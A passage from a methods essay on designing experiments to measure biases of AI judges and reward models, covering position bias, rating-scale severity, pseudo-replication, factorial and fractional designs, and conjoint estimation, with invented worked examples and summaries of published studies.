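|---|---|---|---|
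| Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | +0.48 | 45.7% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | +0.16 | 22.1% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-32B (2025) | −0.01 | 4.9% | 68.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 0.00 | 2.2% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | −0.07 | 1.0% | 83.2% |
| Average of all twelve judges | +0.14 | 15.0% | 64.8% |

The second answer won in both orders only 4.2% of the time on average. The position score isn't enough on its own. Qwen3-32B favoured neither position overall, yet almost a third of its verdicts changed when the answers swapped places.

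The average position score was +0.20 when the judges assessed relevance and +0.06 when they assessed naturalness. It was about +0.20 in English, Norwegian and Spanish but below +0.10 in Hindi, Yoruba and French, although the tasks also differed between languages. An experimenter therefore can't subtract a published position effect from new results and has to counterbalance the order within every condition.

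A judge sometimes picks a different winner when the two responses are shown in the opposite order. Many studies record this as a tie, which loses information. Suppose a judge chooses the bulleted version with 90% probability when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. The most likely verdicts disagree, so the pair counts as a tie, but the average probability is 65%, a clear preference for bullets. *TrustJudge* keeps this preference by adding the probabilities from both orders before picking a winner.

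Counterbalancing also understates the preferences of strongly position-biased judges. If the judge picks the first answer in both orders, the pair adds one vote for the feature and one against. Such pairs pull the estimate towards 50%, so a real preference for bullets would look weaker in Qwen2.5-7B than in a judge that ignored position.

### Judge prompts, rating scales and severity

The order of answers matters only when a judge compares them, but the wording of the instructions affects every format. When Yagubyan gave two judges a second prompt with the same meaning on ten questions, the majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases.

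Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, crossed ten recent models with four rating scales and three levels of prompt detail. The resulting 120 judges rated the sentiment and toxicity of about 500 sentences each, and the researchers converted all the scores to a scale from 1 to 7. Most judges came close to the average human rating, with a typical deviation of 0.11 points. But changing only the scale could move a judge's average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points.

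Most of that instability came from the −3 to 3 scale, on which judges rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that models treat zero as "neutral" rather than as the middle of the range. That could explain the high ratings, because a harmless sentence should score −3 on this scale. They also report that the finer scales, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, had about half the bias of the coarser ones (0.08 points against 0.15). This is weak evidence for fine scales, because the coarse group includes the −3 to 3 scale, whose main problem is where its zero falls.

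In a second task, the same models marked 600 answers to difficult exam questions as correct or incorrect, with the true answer in front of them. They were right 96.5% of the time. With a short prompt, 81.3% of their mistakes were wrong answers marked as correct, compared with 52.4% under a long, detailed prompt. A typical judge made only about 21 mistakes, so the difference is roughly six answers per judge. The kind of mistake depended more on the model than on the prompt. Almost all of Gemini 3.7 Flash's (2026) mistakes were wrong answers marked as correct, while several other models more often marked correct answers as wrong.

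Judges differ even more in severity, the tendency to give high or low scores to the same work. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026) reports on twelve judges that scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which uses a scale from 0 to 1,000. Llama 3.3-70B (2024) scored the essays 30 points above the human marks on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) scored them 189 points below. Yet all twelve judges' scores correlated about equally well with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the correlation, so correlation doesn't measure severity.

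Sunkavalli also used English essays that two trained people had marked. The two people's average marks differed by about 1% of the scale, while the averages of 11 AI judges spanned 15% to 33% of it. Eleven raters will naturally span a wider range than two, but measured by standard deviation, severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much among the judges as between the two people.

A judge's severity does not bias a study of features if it stays constant, because it drops out when the experimenter subtracts one answer's score from the other's. A change in severity partway through can bias the results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) had. If an experimenter scored the plain answers before such an update and the bulleted ones afterwards, the update would look like a heavy penalty for bullets. The same model version should therefore score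 both answers in a pair, close together in time. Sunkavalli found that rescoring 20 fixed essays was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes in the study.

A judge's severity can also vary with the quality of the answer. On two of the four sets of English essays, judges marked good essays more harshly than weak ones, relative to the human marks. On another set, they were harsher on the weak essays. Where a judge compresses the scores of good answers, the same feature will appear to be worth fewer points on a good answer than on a weak one.

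### One model run many times is not many participants

Psychologists gain precision by recruiting more people, but repeated runs of a model may not be equivalent to additional people. In *Expressing Social Emotions*, Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026) used a survey that about 600 people in the United States, Mexico and Chile had taken. The survey asks how strongly someone would express feelings such as pride or guilt in four situations. The researchers gave six language models 48 prompts for each nationality, ran every prompt 190 times and counted each run as one participant.

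They chose a sample size of 190 by running one prompt 300 times, drawing pairs of samples from the replies, and looking for the size at which none of 20 comparisons showed a significant difference. At best, this shows when a model's replies to one prompt have settled down, not how they would change with another prompt. It is also a poor test of settling down, because two samples from the same pool should differ significantly about one time in twenty at any size.

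The near-identical repeats affected the analysis of variance, a standard method for separating the effects of several factors. Its F-statistic divides the variation a factor explains by the unexplained variation among observations, so a large F normally indicates a real effect. Near-identical repeats inflate F because they add many observations with very little unexplained variation. For OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini (the appendix calls it o4-mini), F reached 167,746 for the match between pleasant emotions and pleasant situations. That effect was large, accounting for 35% of the variation. Another combination of factors had an F of 3,729 but accounted for only 0.8%.

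Bhattacharyya and colleagues recognised that their runs were repeated measurements and switched to the Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks. But that test also assumes independent observations, so it doesn't solve the problem.

Treating repeated runs as independent observations, a mistake statisticians call pseudo-replication, inflates F. In an invented example, a feature changes a judge's score by +1.0, +0.8, +0.2, −0.4 and −0.6 on five questions. The average change is 0.2 and F is 0.4, so there is no evidence of a general effect. If the judge gives exactly the same scores in 190 runs, the average is still 0.2, but an analyst who counts 950 independent observations will get an F of about 95. The extra runs add no information about how the feature would affect other questions.

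With J questions and K runs of each, the number of independent scores that the data are worth is roughly

n = JK / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the share of the variation that lies between questions rather than between runs. In Yagubyan's data that share was 55%. Scoring 29 answers 50 times each produces 1,450 scores, but they are worth only about 52 independent ones. Raising the number of runs to 190 would leave the figure at 52, while doubling the number of questions would double it.

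Some repetition is still useful for measuring how much a judge's verdicts vary between identical runs. In Yagubyan's trials, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini departed from their majority verdict about 14% of the time at the default setting for temperature, which controls randomness. Even at temperature zero, the rates were 2.8% and 7.9%. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends reporting the spread of ratings for each item, because an average can hide systematic disagreement. However, repetition can't correct a judge's bias. Sunkavalli found that averaging more runs makes a severe judge's score steadier but no closer to the human score.

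### Analysing results by question

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises planning the sample around the number of distinct prompts. For each prompt, the simplest analysis averages each version's verdicts over all runs and both orders, then subtracts one average from the other. An ordinary confidence interval for the mean of these differences is valid if the prompts are independent.

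*Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) uses a randomisation test built on the same principle. Each item has one value for the clean prompt and one for the prompt with language errors, and for most items each value covers both orders of the answer options. In each of 10,000 rounds, the test swaps each item's two values with 50% probability and recalculates the average difference. The p-value is roughly the share of rounds with a difference at least as large as the real one. Extra runs add no items to swap, so they can't inflate the sample size.

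Studies with several features or judge prompts can use a mixed-effects model, which estimates the variation from each source separately. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) recommends this as a remedy for the "fixed-effect fallacy", in which a researcher treats a handful of examples as if they were the whole population. For one feature the model is

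score = a + u + (β + v) × feature + noise

Here β is the feature's average effect, u is the difference between a question's baseline and the average baseline a, and v is the difference between the feature's effect on that question and β. Leaving out v is a common mistake. Baselines can then vary between questions, but the feature's effect is treated as the same for all of them, which again makes β look too certain.

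The right cluster can be larger than a single pair. PRIMEAPE's 2,205 comparisons come from only 243 instructions, because five answers to one instruction make ten pairs. An unusual instruction affects all ten, so an analyst should put them in the same cluster.

Adding more judges doesn't provide independent participants either. In PRIMEAPE, the five judges that best matched human verdicts agreed with one another more than with people. When one of the five was wrong, any given other was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time, compared with 38% overall. If all five reward bullets, that is weaker evidence about AI judges in general than the same result from five independent judges would be.

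## Factorial designs: varying several features at once

A counterfactual pair shows how a judge responds to one feature in one kind of answer. List formatting might add a point to a short answer and nothing to a long one, and an experimenter who only formats short answers would miss this difference. A full factorial design, like the field trials Fisher proposed, tests every combination of feature levels. Three features with two levels each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and k such features give 2^k.

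### Main effects and interactions

In an invented example, the features are list formatting (A), added length (B) and a factual error (C). Each combination has a code, with 1 for a feature that is present and 0 for one that is absent, so 101 is an answer with a list and an error but no added length. The scores are averages over many questions.

| Invented mean scores | No error | Error | Change due to the error |
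|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and short | 6.0 (000) | 4.0 (001) | −2.0 |
| List, short | 6.8 (100) | 5.2 (101) | −1.6 |
| Plain, long | 6.4 (010) | 4.8 (011) | −1.6 |
| List, long | 6.8 (110) | 5.6 (111) | −1.2 |

The main effect of a feature is the average of the four scores with it minus the average of the four without it:

- A = 6.1 − 5.3 = +0.8
- B = 5.9 − 5.5 = +0.4
- C = 4.9 − 6.5 = −1.6

A two-way interaction is half the difference between one feature's effect when the other is present and its effect when the other is absent. Lists add 0.6 points to long answers and 1.0 to short ones, so the interaction AB is (0.6 − 1.0)/2 = −0.2 points.

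- AB = ½(0.6 − 1.0) = −0.2
- AC = ½(1.0 − 0.6) = +0.2
- BC = ½(0.6 − 0.2) = +0.2

For any number of two-level features, let z be +1 when a feature is present and −1 when it is absent, and let ȳ be the mean score of a combination. Summing over all combinations,

main effect of A = Σ z_A ȳ / 2^(k−1)

interaction AB = Σ z_A z_B ȳ / 2^(k−1)

A three-way interaction multiplies three signs in the same way. It is zero here.

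Each interaction looks small, but together length and lists reduce the penalty for an error by 40%, from 2.0 points in a short, plain answer to 1.2 in a long one with lists. A developer who knew only the main effect of −1.6 would miss this difference.

Regression software often codes features as 0 and 1 instead, which changes the coefficients without changing the scores they describe:

score = 6.0 + 0.8A + 0.4B − 2.0C − 0.4AB + 0.4AC + 0.4BC

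The interactions are now twice as large, and the coefficient on C is the effect of an error in a plain, short answer instead of the average effect of an error. Published tables use both codings, so readers have to check which one each table uses before comparing them.

The alternative, changing one feature at a time and scoring only 000, 100, 010 and 001, uses the data less efficiently. With eight noisy scores, the one-at-a-time design has two per combination, so it estimates each effect by comparing two scores with two. The factorial design compares four with four for every feature, which halves the variance of each estimate. With the one-at-a-time design, the experimenter also has to predict the scores of the four unmeasured combinations. Adding the three effects to the baseline predicts 5.2 for the long, formatted answer with an error, which actually scores 5.6.

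Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, show how badly such guesses can fail, although they studied models that write code, not judges. They varied the prompt by crossing three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency, then tested each of the 27 combinations on 164 programming problems. With no extra instructions, GPT-4o-mini (2024) solved 73.8% of the problems. Asking only for the code in JSON, a structured data format, raised this to 79.3%. But JSON's main effect, averaged over all personas and levels of urgency, was in the opposite direction, lowering the rate from 78.1% to 75.4%.

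GPT-4o-mini also scored below the additive prediction in all eight combinations that changed all three factors, by up to 12.2 points. These eight shortfalls are not independent, because each prediction adds the three single-change scores and subtracts the same baseline twice. An unusually low baseline therefore raises all eight predictions, and the baseline of 73.8% was near the bottom of the range for the 27 combinations. GPT-4.1 (2025) scored slightly above its predictions on average.

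### Running half the combinations

A fractional factorial design uses only a chosen subset of the combinations. In the invented example, the experimenter might run only 100, 010, 001 and 111. This subset looks well balanced because each feature is present in half the answers and every pair of features appears in all four combinations.

| Combination | Invented score | A | B | C | B × C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
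| 100 | 6.8 | + | − | − | + |
| 010 | 6.4 | − | + | − | − |
| 001 | 4.0 | − | − | + | − |
| 111 | 5.6 | + | + | + | + |

The effect of A is now (6.8 + 5.6)/2 − (6.4 + 4.0)/2 = +1.0, although the full design gave +0.8. In every row of the table, the sign for A matches the sign for B × C, so the new estimate is the sum of the A effect and the BC interaction, 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0. Statisticians call this aliasing. In the same way, B appears as +0.6 because its effect is combined with AC, and C appears as −1.8 because its effect is combined with AB. Testing more questions would make the +1.0 estimate more precise, but it would not separate A from BC.

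The other four combinations (000, 110, 101 and 011) give A minus BC instead, or +0.6. Averaging the two halves cancels BC and leaves A, which is +0.8.

An experimenter can work out the aliases before collecting any data. In the chosen half, the product A × B × C is always +1. Multiplying both sides by A gives B × C = A, because A × A is always +1. The design's resolution, which statisticians write as a Roman numeral, is the number of letters in the shortest product that stays constant.

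| Resolution | What main effects are aliased with | What two-way interactions are aliased with |
|---|---|---|
| III | Two-way interactions | Main effects |
| IV | Three-way interactions | Other two-way interactions |
| V | Four-way interactions | Three-way interactions |

The entries give the lowest-order effects that can cause trouble. Experimenters usually justify running a fraction of the full design by assuming that interactions among many features tend to be small. This assumption is reasonable at resolution V. At resolution III the experimenter is assuming that no two features interact, but whether they do is often one of the things a study of an AI judge is meant to find out.

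### When a fraction is worth the trouble

Fractional designs make sense when each combination is expensive to set up. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) tested five changes to the design of a small language model, which gave 32 combinations, each requiring a new model to be trained. Sengupta trained 16 of them twice in a resolution V design, which took 32 training runs instead of 64. One change, an attention gate, lowered the model's prediction error by 0.019 when added alone to the basic model. Averaged across the selected combinations, it had no detectable benefit (a change of +0.0018). Because only half the combinations were trained, this average also includes the interaction among the other four changes.

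Extra combinations are rarely hard to produce for machine judges. A script can attach any combination of strings to an answer, and a rewriting model can follow three instructions as readily as one. A fraction does put more answers into each combination, but Chen (2026), in *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization*, shows that this brings no gain on average in the precision that an experimenter can estimate from the data. Suppose the judge scores 800 answers, each in one version. The full design puts 100 in each of eight combinations and the half fraction puts 200 in each of four, but both estimate the main effect of A by comparing 400 answers with the other 400. If the aliased effects vary from answer to answer, the fraction's true variance is slightly lower on average, but the usual standard errors don't reflect this. With a fixed number of calls, then, the experimenter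 may as well run every combination and avoid the aliasing.

The total number of calls can still be a constraint. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, planned 242 configurations but completed only 167, mainly because of rate limits on GPT-5.1 and a database that needed resetting between groups of runs. If an experiment stops early, the completed runs are an unplanned fraction of the design, and the experimenter should work out which effects that fraction mixes together.

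Checking the rewritten versions by hand is also slow, because eight versions of each of 200 answers make 1,600 texts to read. One solution is to write only four versions of each answer, using 100, 010, 001 and 111 for a random half of the questions and the other four combinations for the rest. This cuts the reading to 800 texts, and the pooled data still contain all eight combinations.

Another is to run the full grid on a few items first. Weihrauch, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology*, had GPT-5 (2025) read microscope slides under 72 combinations of image size, magnification, number of images and presentation method. They first tried all 72 on 100 slides. Because this gave them only 20 slides per task, they treated the stage as exploratory and carried forward only the largest and most consistent effect,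 which was that showing GPT-5 all the images together usually worked better than asking about each separately and taking a vote. They confirmed this on the full set of 934 questions, then fixed that factor and ran the remaining 36 combinations on the full set.

### A full grid of job candidates

*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) shows how large a grid a cheap judge allows. The researchers, who work at Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers, reported matching each of 10,800 invented software developer profiles with 16 project briefs, for a total of 172,800 pairs. Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) read each pair in French, rated the probability of hiring from 0 to 10 and gave a short justification.

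The profiles varied in skills, experience, working arrangements, reputation on the platform, daily rate, previous employer, education and first name. The names suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arab man. The briefs varied in the recruiter's gender, the size of the company, and whether the work was remote or full-time. A freelancer who has completed no projects can't have client ratings, so Hoffmann and colleagues merged projects, ratings and a platform badge into a single reputation feature with five levels.

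The levels they list multiply to 21,600 profiles, twice the reported number. This may be an error in the list or the count. If half the combinations were missing, some effects could be aliased, depending on which half.

They ran each pair three times at temperature zero and averaged the scores. Scores differed between runs for only 2.48% of pairs, and by at most one point. The repeats added little, and using those calls on new briefs might have been more useful. All 16 briefs describe the same six-month project at €400 a day and require five years of experience, so the grid covers many candidates for essentially one job.

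The scores averaged 6.5, with a standard deviation of 1.3, and ranged from 3 to 9. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted an additive model, which gives each level a fixed number of points and sums them. They measured each level against a strong reference candidate, a European man with a master's degree who matched the brief.

| Difference from the reference candidate | Change in Gemini 2.0 Flash's score |
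|---|---|
| Less experience than required | −2.25 |
| No reputation on the platform | −1.2 |
| Distant skills | −0.7 |
| Daily rate above or below €400 | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Prefers remote work when the brief requires presence on site | −0.5 |
| Closely related skills | −0.3 |
| Prefers part-time work | −0.09 (not significant) |
| More experience than required | +0.07 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
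| European woman's name | +0.002 (not significant) |
| Arab man's name | +0.001 (not significant) |

A recruiter would expect most of these results, but Gemini 2.0 Flash surprisingly marked candidates down for charging less than the client had offered. One of its justifications was that a low rate might indicate limited experience, even though the profile stated the candidate's experience and the design varied it independently of the rate. The prompt may have contributed, because the probability of hiring someone is a different question from how well they fit the project.

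The average effect of a name was practically zero, but Hoffmann and colleagues found interactions between names and other features, which can cancel out in the average. An Arab man's name lowered the reference candidate's score by 0.026. It also reduced the penalty for inexperience by 0.071, so an inexperienced candidate with an Arab man's name scored about 0.045 higher than one with a European man's name. Compared with men, women lost more for charging too little and less for charging too much.

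Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that the model applies "fundamentally different evaluation criteria" to different groups. That conclusion seems too strong. The 0.071 difference is about 3% of the penalty for inexperience, and with 172,800 pairs even a small difference can be statistically significant. Differences this small would mostly matter between candidates who were otherwise tied.

Ties are common when a recruiter ranks similar people, so the researchers also asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to rank groups of three. Skills became by far the most important feature, and names and education gained weight. But the researchers report each weight as a share of the total, so when the share for experience falls, other shares must rise even if nothing else changes. It's also unclear how the model produced the rankings, because the published ranking prompt is identical to the scoring prompt, which asks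 for one score for one profile. In a separate grid for writers of search-engine content, a woman's name significantly lowered the average score, so the near-zero effect for developers doesn't carry over even to another occupation on the same platform.

### What an R-squared of 0.90 means

The additive model accounted for 90% of the variance in the developers' scores. Hoffmann and colleagues take this as a sign that Gemini 2.0 Flash behaves, in this setting, as if it were adding weighted attributes. They also fitted a random forest, a flexible model that can pick up interactions, which accounted for 93% of the variance in the data used to fit it. If the forest was flexible enough, this small improvement is decent evidence that large interactions among these inputs were rare.

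The remaining 10% of the variance is not negligible. With a standard deviation of 1.3, it leaves a typical error of 1.3 × √0.10, or about 0.41 points. That is larger than the penalty for closely related skills and about six times the largest interaction quoted above. Randomness between runs can't explain much of it, because the scores hardly changed from run to run. If the scores were all whole numbers, rounding would add a variance of about 0.08, roughly half of the unexplained 0.17. The rest would have to come from interactions or from features of the briefs that the additive model left out.

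The invented judge shows how much a high R-squared can hide. An additive model of its eight scores has an R-squared of 0.97, even though the penalty for an error falls from 2.0 points to 1.2 as the answer gets longer and gains a list. The main effect of the error is so large that it dominates the total variance, and the interactions are a small share of it. An experimenter who wants to know whether flattery softens the penalty for an error should look at that interaction directly. (Formal tests of additivity come later.)

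R-squared also depends on which levels the experimenter includes. Without the four answers that contain an error, the same invented judge has an R-squared of 0.91, so the unexplained share triples. Likewise, many of the developers had one year of experience for a job that required five, which added a lot of easily explained variance. A grid of well-qualified candidates might well have given a lower R-squared.

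A good fit also doesn't show how the model reaches its scores. Hoffmann and colleagues say they use the regression as a summary and don't assume that the model computes a weighted sum.

### RM-Bench: correctness crossed with style

Correctness is the most useful factor to include when studying judges of answers, because the effect of style can then be compared with the effect of correctness. A well-known early example is *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a test for reward models. It contains 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, code, mathematics and safety, each with a right and a wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, but an uncensored model wrote the harmful ones. GPT-4o then produced three versions of every answer: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text.

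Liu and colleagues compared each of the three right versions with each of the three wrong ones, giving nine pairings per prompt, and sorted the pairings into three groups. In the Easy group the right answer has the more elaborate style, in the Normal group both answers have the same style, and in the Hard group the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. A reward model unaffected by style would be about equally accurate on all three. The table shows the percentage of pairings in which the right answer scored higher.

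| Reward model (year) | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 (2024) | 86.5 | 71.3 | 43.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward (2024) | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct-v1.0 (2023) | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B (2025) | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
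| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M (2025) | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

The first four rows are older results. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best overall average in 2024 but scored below chance when the wrong answer was more elaborate. SOLAR, a chat model that Liu and colleagues used as a reward model, had the opposite leaning and did best when the wrong answer was plainer. The last three rows come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). Its best model scores almost the same on Easy and Hard, while its smallest still has a gap of 35 points. Shinoda and colleagues found that existing corrections for style bias raised Hard accuracy but consistently lowered Easy accuracy, so a single average could hide a correction's effects.

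RM-Bench has no concise answers with Markdown, so it isn't a complete factorial design for style. The experimenter can measure the effect of Markdown only on detailed answers. Making answers detailed also lengthened them much more in some subjects than in others. Right answers about general knowledge grew from an average of 40 tokens to 351, but code grew only from 503 to 628. In the safety questions, right answers averaged 385 tokens with Markdown and 172 after GPT-4o had removed it. GPT-4o had instructions to leave the content alone, but it seems to have cut some, because headings and asterisks are unlikely to account for more than half the text. The detailed wrong answers about general knowledge were also about 16% longer than the right ones, so even the Normal pairings don't match length exactly.

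Accuracy is also limited because it records only which answer won. Suppose a reward model gives 5 points for correctness and 2 for Markdown. It would get every Hard pairing right and score 100% throughout. But whenever two answers were equally correct, it would prefer the one with Markdown, and training on its scores would push a model towards Markdown. To find this preference, the experimenter has to keep the scores and calculate the main effects.

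### Comments in working and broken code

Weon and Kang did so in *When Residualization Helps an Audit* (September 2026), an audit that used computer code. Code has two advantages over prose, because running a program shows whether it passes its tests, and adding comments doesn't change what it does.

They took 353 short programming problems, each with a correct solution, and broke each solution with one small change, such as replacing a cube with a fourth power. They kept a broken version only if it failed the tests. Then they wrote a commented version of each program, with an explanatory note at the top and further comments inside, and ran the tests again. This gave a 2 × 2 design with 1,412 programs. The judge was OpenAssistant's DeBERTa-v3-base, an open reward model from 2023.

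| Comparison | Change in DeBERTa-v3-base's score |
|---|---|
| Adding comments to correct code | +0.083 |
| Adding comments to broken code | +0.154 |
| Correct instead of broken, without comments | +0.158 |
| Correct instead of broken, with comments | +0.087 |

Averaging each pair of rows gives a main effect of +0.12 for comments and +0.12 for correctness, so this reward model rewarded comments as much as working code. The interaction is −0.04 because correctness made less difference when the code had comments. In comparisons between uncommented correct code and commented broken code, the two effects almost cancelled out, and the correct code scored higher only 50.7% of the time. That rose to 61.5% when the correct code had the comments instead.

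Comments make code easier to read, so a general reward model might reasonably give points for them. Weon and Kang limit their claim to correctness as the tests measure it. Still, few developers would want a reward model that treats comments as a full substitute for working code.

The tool that Weon and Kang used to break programs also standardised their layout, while the correct programs kept their original layout. Layout was therefore confounded with correctness, and a simple classifier could partly tell broken programs from correct ones by formatting alone. Weon and Kang fixed this by passing all the programs through the same tool, and the difference disappeared.

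The effect sizes depended heavily on the problems. On HumanEval, another set of programming tasks, the same reward model added 1.24 points for comments and only 0.04 for correctness, and it scored commented broken code above uncommented correct code 98.6% of the time. The direction of the effect depended on the model, and DeBERTa-v3-large-v2, a larger one from the same family, lowered its scores for comments by 0.34 on correct code and 0.25 on broken code. Weon and Kang also tested three recent AI judges, including Claude Opus 5. These judges separated correct from broken code much better than the reward model did and showed no overall dependence on formatting.

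The most awkward result for the method was that the effect of comments changed sign with the template used to write them. Weon and Kang wrote three more commenting templates and used DeBERTa-v3-base to score the resulting programs on the original problems. On correct code, the first template had raised the score by 0.083. The second lowered it by 0.159, although its programs had nearly the same length and the same number of comment lines as the first's. The third, which put a short comment at the end of each statement, lowered the score by 1.150, and the fourth, which added an opening note and blank lines, lowered it by 0.340. An experimenter who used only one template could have concluded that this reward model rewards comments or that it strongly penalizes them, depending on the template.

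## Conjoint designs: measuring trade-offs from choices

A full factorial grid soon becomes too large to write. Six features with three levels each make 729 versions of every answer. A conjoint experiment samples from the grid. For each trial, the experimenter draws a level for every feature at random, writes an answer with those levels, and does the same for a competing answer. Conjoint researchers call each combination of levels a profile. The two profiles usually differ in several features, so a single choice reveals little. Over many trials, the random draws let the experimenter estimate how much each feature contributed to the choices.

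### Ratings and choices

Respondents may score profiles (a rating-based conjoint) or choose between them (a choice-based one), and some studies ask for both. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed each of 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of AI hiring systems. The systems varied in who makes the final decision, how often they wrongly reject qualified applicants, and whether they come with an explanation, a human alternative, an appeal to a person or an independent bias audit. These features combine to give 144 possible profiles. Respondents chose the system they would rather face in each pair and rated both on a five-point scale.

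With an AI judge, forced choices avoid the ceiling that compresses high scores, and they match how developers use judges to compare pairs of answers. A reward model scores each profile separately, so the experimenter can regress the scores on the features without needing choices. Converting the scores into winners first would discard how far apart the two profiles scored.

### The average marginal component effect

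The standard summary of a choice-based conjoint is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which the political scientists Jens Hainmueller, Daniel Hopkins and Teppei Yamamoto introduced in 2014. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, give a formal definition, which reads as follows when the respondent is a judge:

AMCE = E[Ȳ(ℓ, A) − Ȳ(ℓ₀, A)]

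Here ℓ is the level of interest, ℓ₀ is a reference level, and A is the answer's other features, drawn from a distribution the experimenter chose. Ȳ(ℓ, A) is the probability that the judge picks an answer with these levels, averaged over questions and competing answers. Among the job seekers, for example, a right of appeal had an AMCE of 0.156, so it raised the probability of choosing a system by 15.6 percentage points on average. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised it by 28.5 points.

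A related quantity is the marginal mean, μ(ℓ) = E[Ȳ(ℓ, A)], the probability that the judge picks an answer with level ℓ, averaged over its other features. The AMCE is the difference between two marginal means, μ(ℓ) − μ(ℓ₀) (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026, *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*). Marginal means are useful when a feature has several levels. If length is 100, 300 or 600 words, changing the reference length changes the AMCEs but not the marginal means.

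If the experimenter draws every feature independently, the estimated AMCE for lists is the judge's pick rate for answers with a list minus its pick rate for answers without one. An ordinary least-squares regression of the choices on all the feature levels estimates every AMCE at once. Molitor and colleagues show that this works even if the features interact, because randomisation guarantees that each coefficient equals the corresponding AMCE. The standard errors should account for several choices by the same respondent or, for a machine judge, several choices on the same question.

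### Which assumptions hold for separate calls

The estimate depends on four assumptions. One is that earlier comparisons don't affect later choices, which holds automatically if the experimenter sends each comparison to the judge in a separate call with no record of the others.

| Assumption | With a separate call for each comparison |
|---|---|
| No carryover: earlier comparisons don't affect this choice | Holds by construction |
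| Randomisation: the levels don't depend on the question or on each other | Holds for the assigned levels, but a rewrite may change other features too |
| No order effect: a profile's position doesn't affect the choice | Often false |
| Consistency: an assigned level means the same thing each time | Doubtful for text |

Carryover returns if the experimenter puts ten comparisons into one prompt to save money.

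The assumption about order can fail completely. *A behavioral benchmark for LLM booking agents* reports on 28 models choosing between hotels. Llama 3.2 1B (2024) always picked by position, and Mistral 7B (2023) did so 99.5% of the time. A regression on such choices still produces coefficients for price and star rating, but both are noise around zero. GPT-5.4 (2026) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) picked the first hotel close to half the time. Randomising the order averages out a position bias, but the share of first-position choices should still appear next to the AMCEs. A judge that ignores the content will have AMCEs near zero and could otherwise be mistaken for an unbiased one.

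Consistency is harder to ensure because a level such as "contains a factual error" covers both a wrong date and a dangerous drug dose, whereas "available" means the same thing every time a job seeker reads it. Weon and Kang's commenting templates changed the sign of the effect of comments, which shows that the wording of a single level can matter a great deal. The experimenter can write several versions of each level and pick among them at random, so that the AMCE is an average over those versions.

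### Part-worths and exchange rates

To predict a particular contest, or to calculate how much of one feature makes up for another, the experimenter needs a model of how the features combine. The usual choice is the conditional logit model, which gives each answer a utility

U = V + ε

V is the sum of the answer's part-worths, and ε is a random term for everything that the listed features don't capture. As *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) explains, if the random terms are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a hump-shaped curve with a long right tail), the probability that answer j has the highest utility is

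P(j) = exp(V_j) / Σ exp(V_k)

The sum runs over all the answers offered. With two answers, the formula reduces to sigmoid(V₁ − V₂), the same curve most reward models use.

Suppose a judge has part-worths of +0.8 for a list, +0.3 for flattery and −1.2 for a factual error. An answer with a list and one error has V = −0.4, and a plain correct answer has V = 0. The flawed answer therefore wins with probability sigmoid(−0.4), or 40%. Adding flattery to the flawed answer raises its V to −0.1 and its probability of winning to 47.5%.

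The exchange rate between two features is the ratio of their part-worths. For this judge, a list offsets 67% of the penalty for an error (0.8/1.2), and a list with flattery offsets 92%. Ratios are the safest way to compare judges because part-worths in the logit model are in units of the random term. A second judge with the same priorities and half the random variation would have part-worths of +1.6, +0.6 and −2.4. It would pick the answer with a list and an error only 31% of the time, but its exchange rates would be the same.

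The next table gives the AMCEs of the first judge if each feature is present in half the answers, independently of the others.

| Invented judge | Part-worth | Marginal mean with feature | Marginal mean without | AMCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | +0.8 | 0.582 | 0.418 | +0.164 |
| Flattery | +0.3 | 0.530 | 0.470 | +0.061 |
| Factual error | −1.2 | 0.374 | 0.626 | −0.252 |

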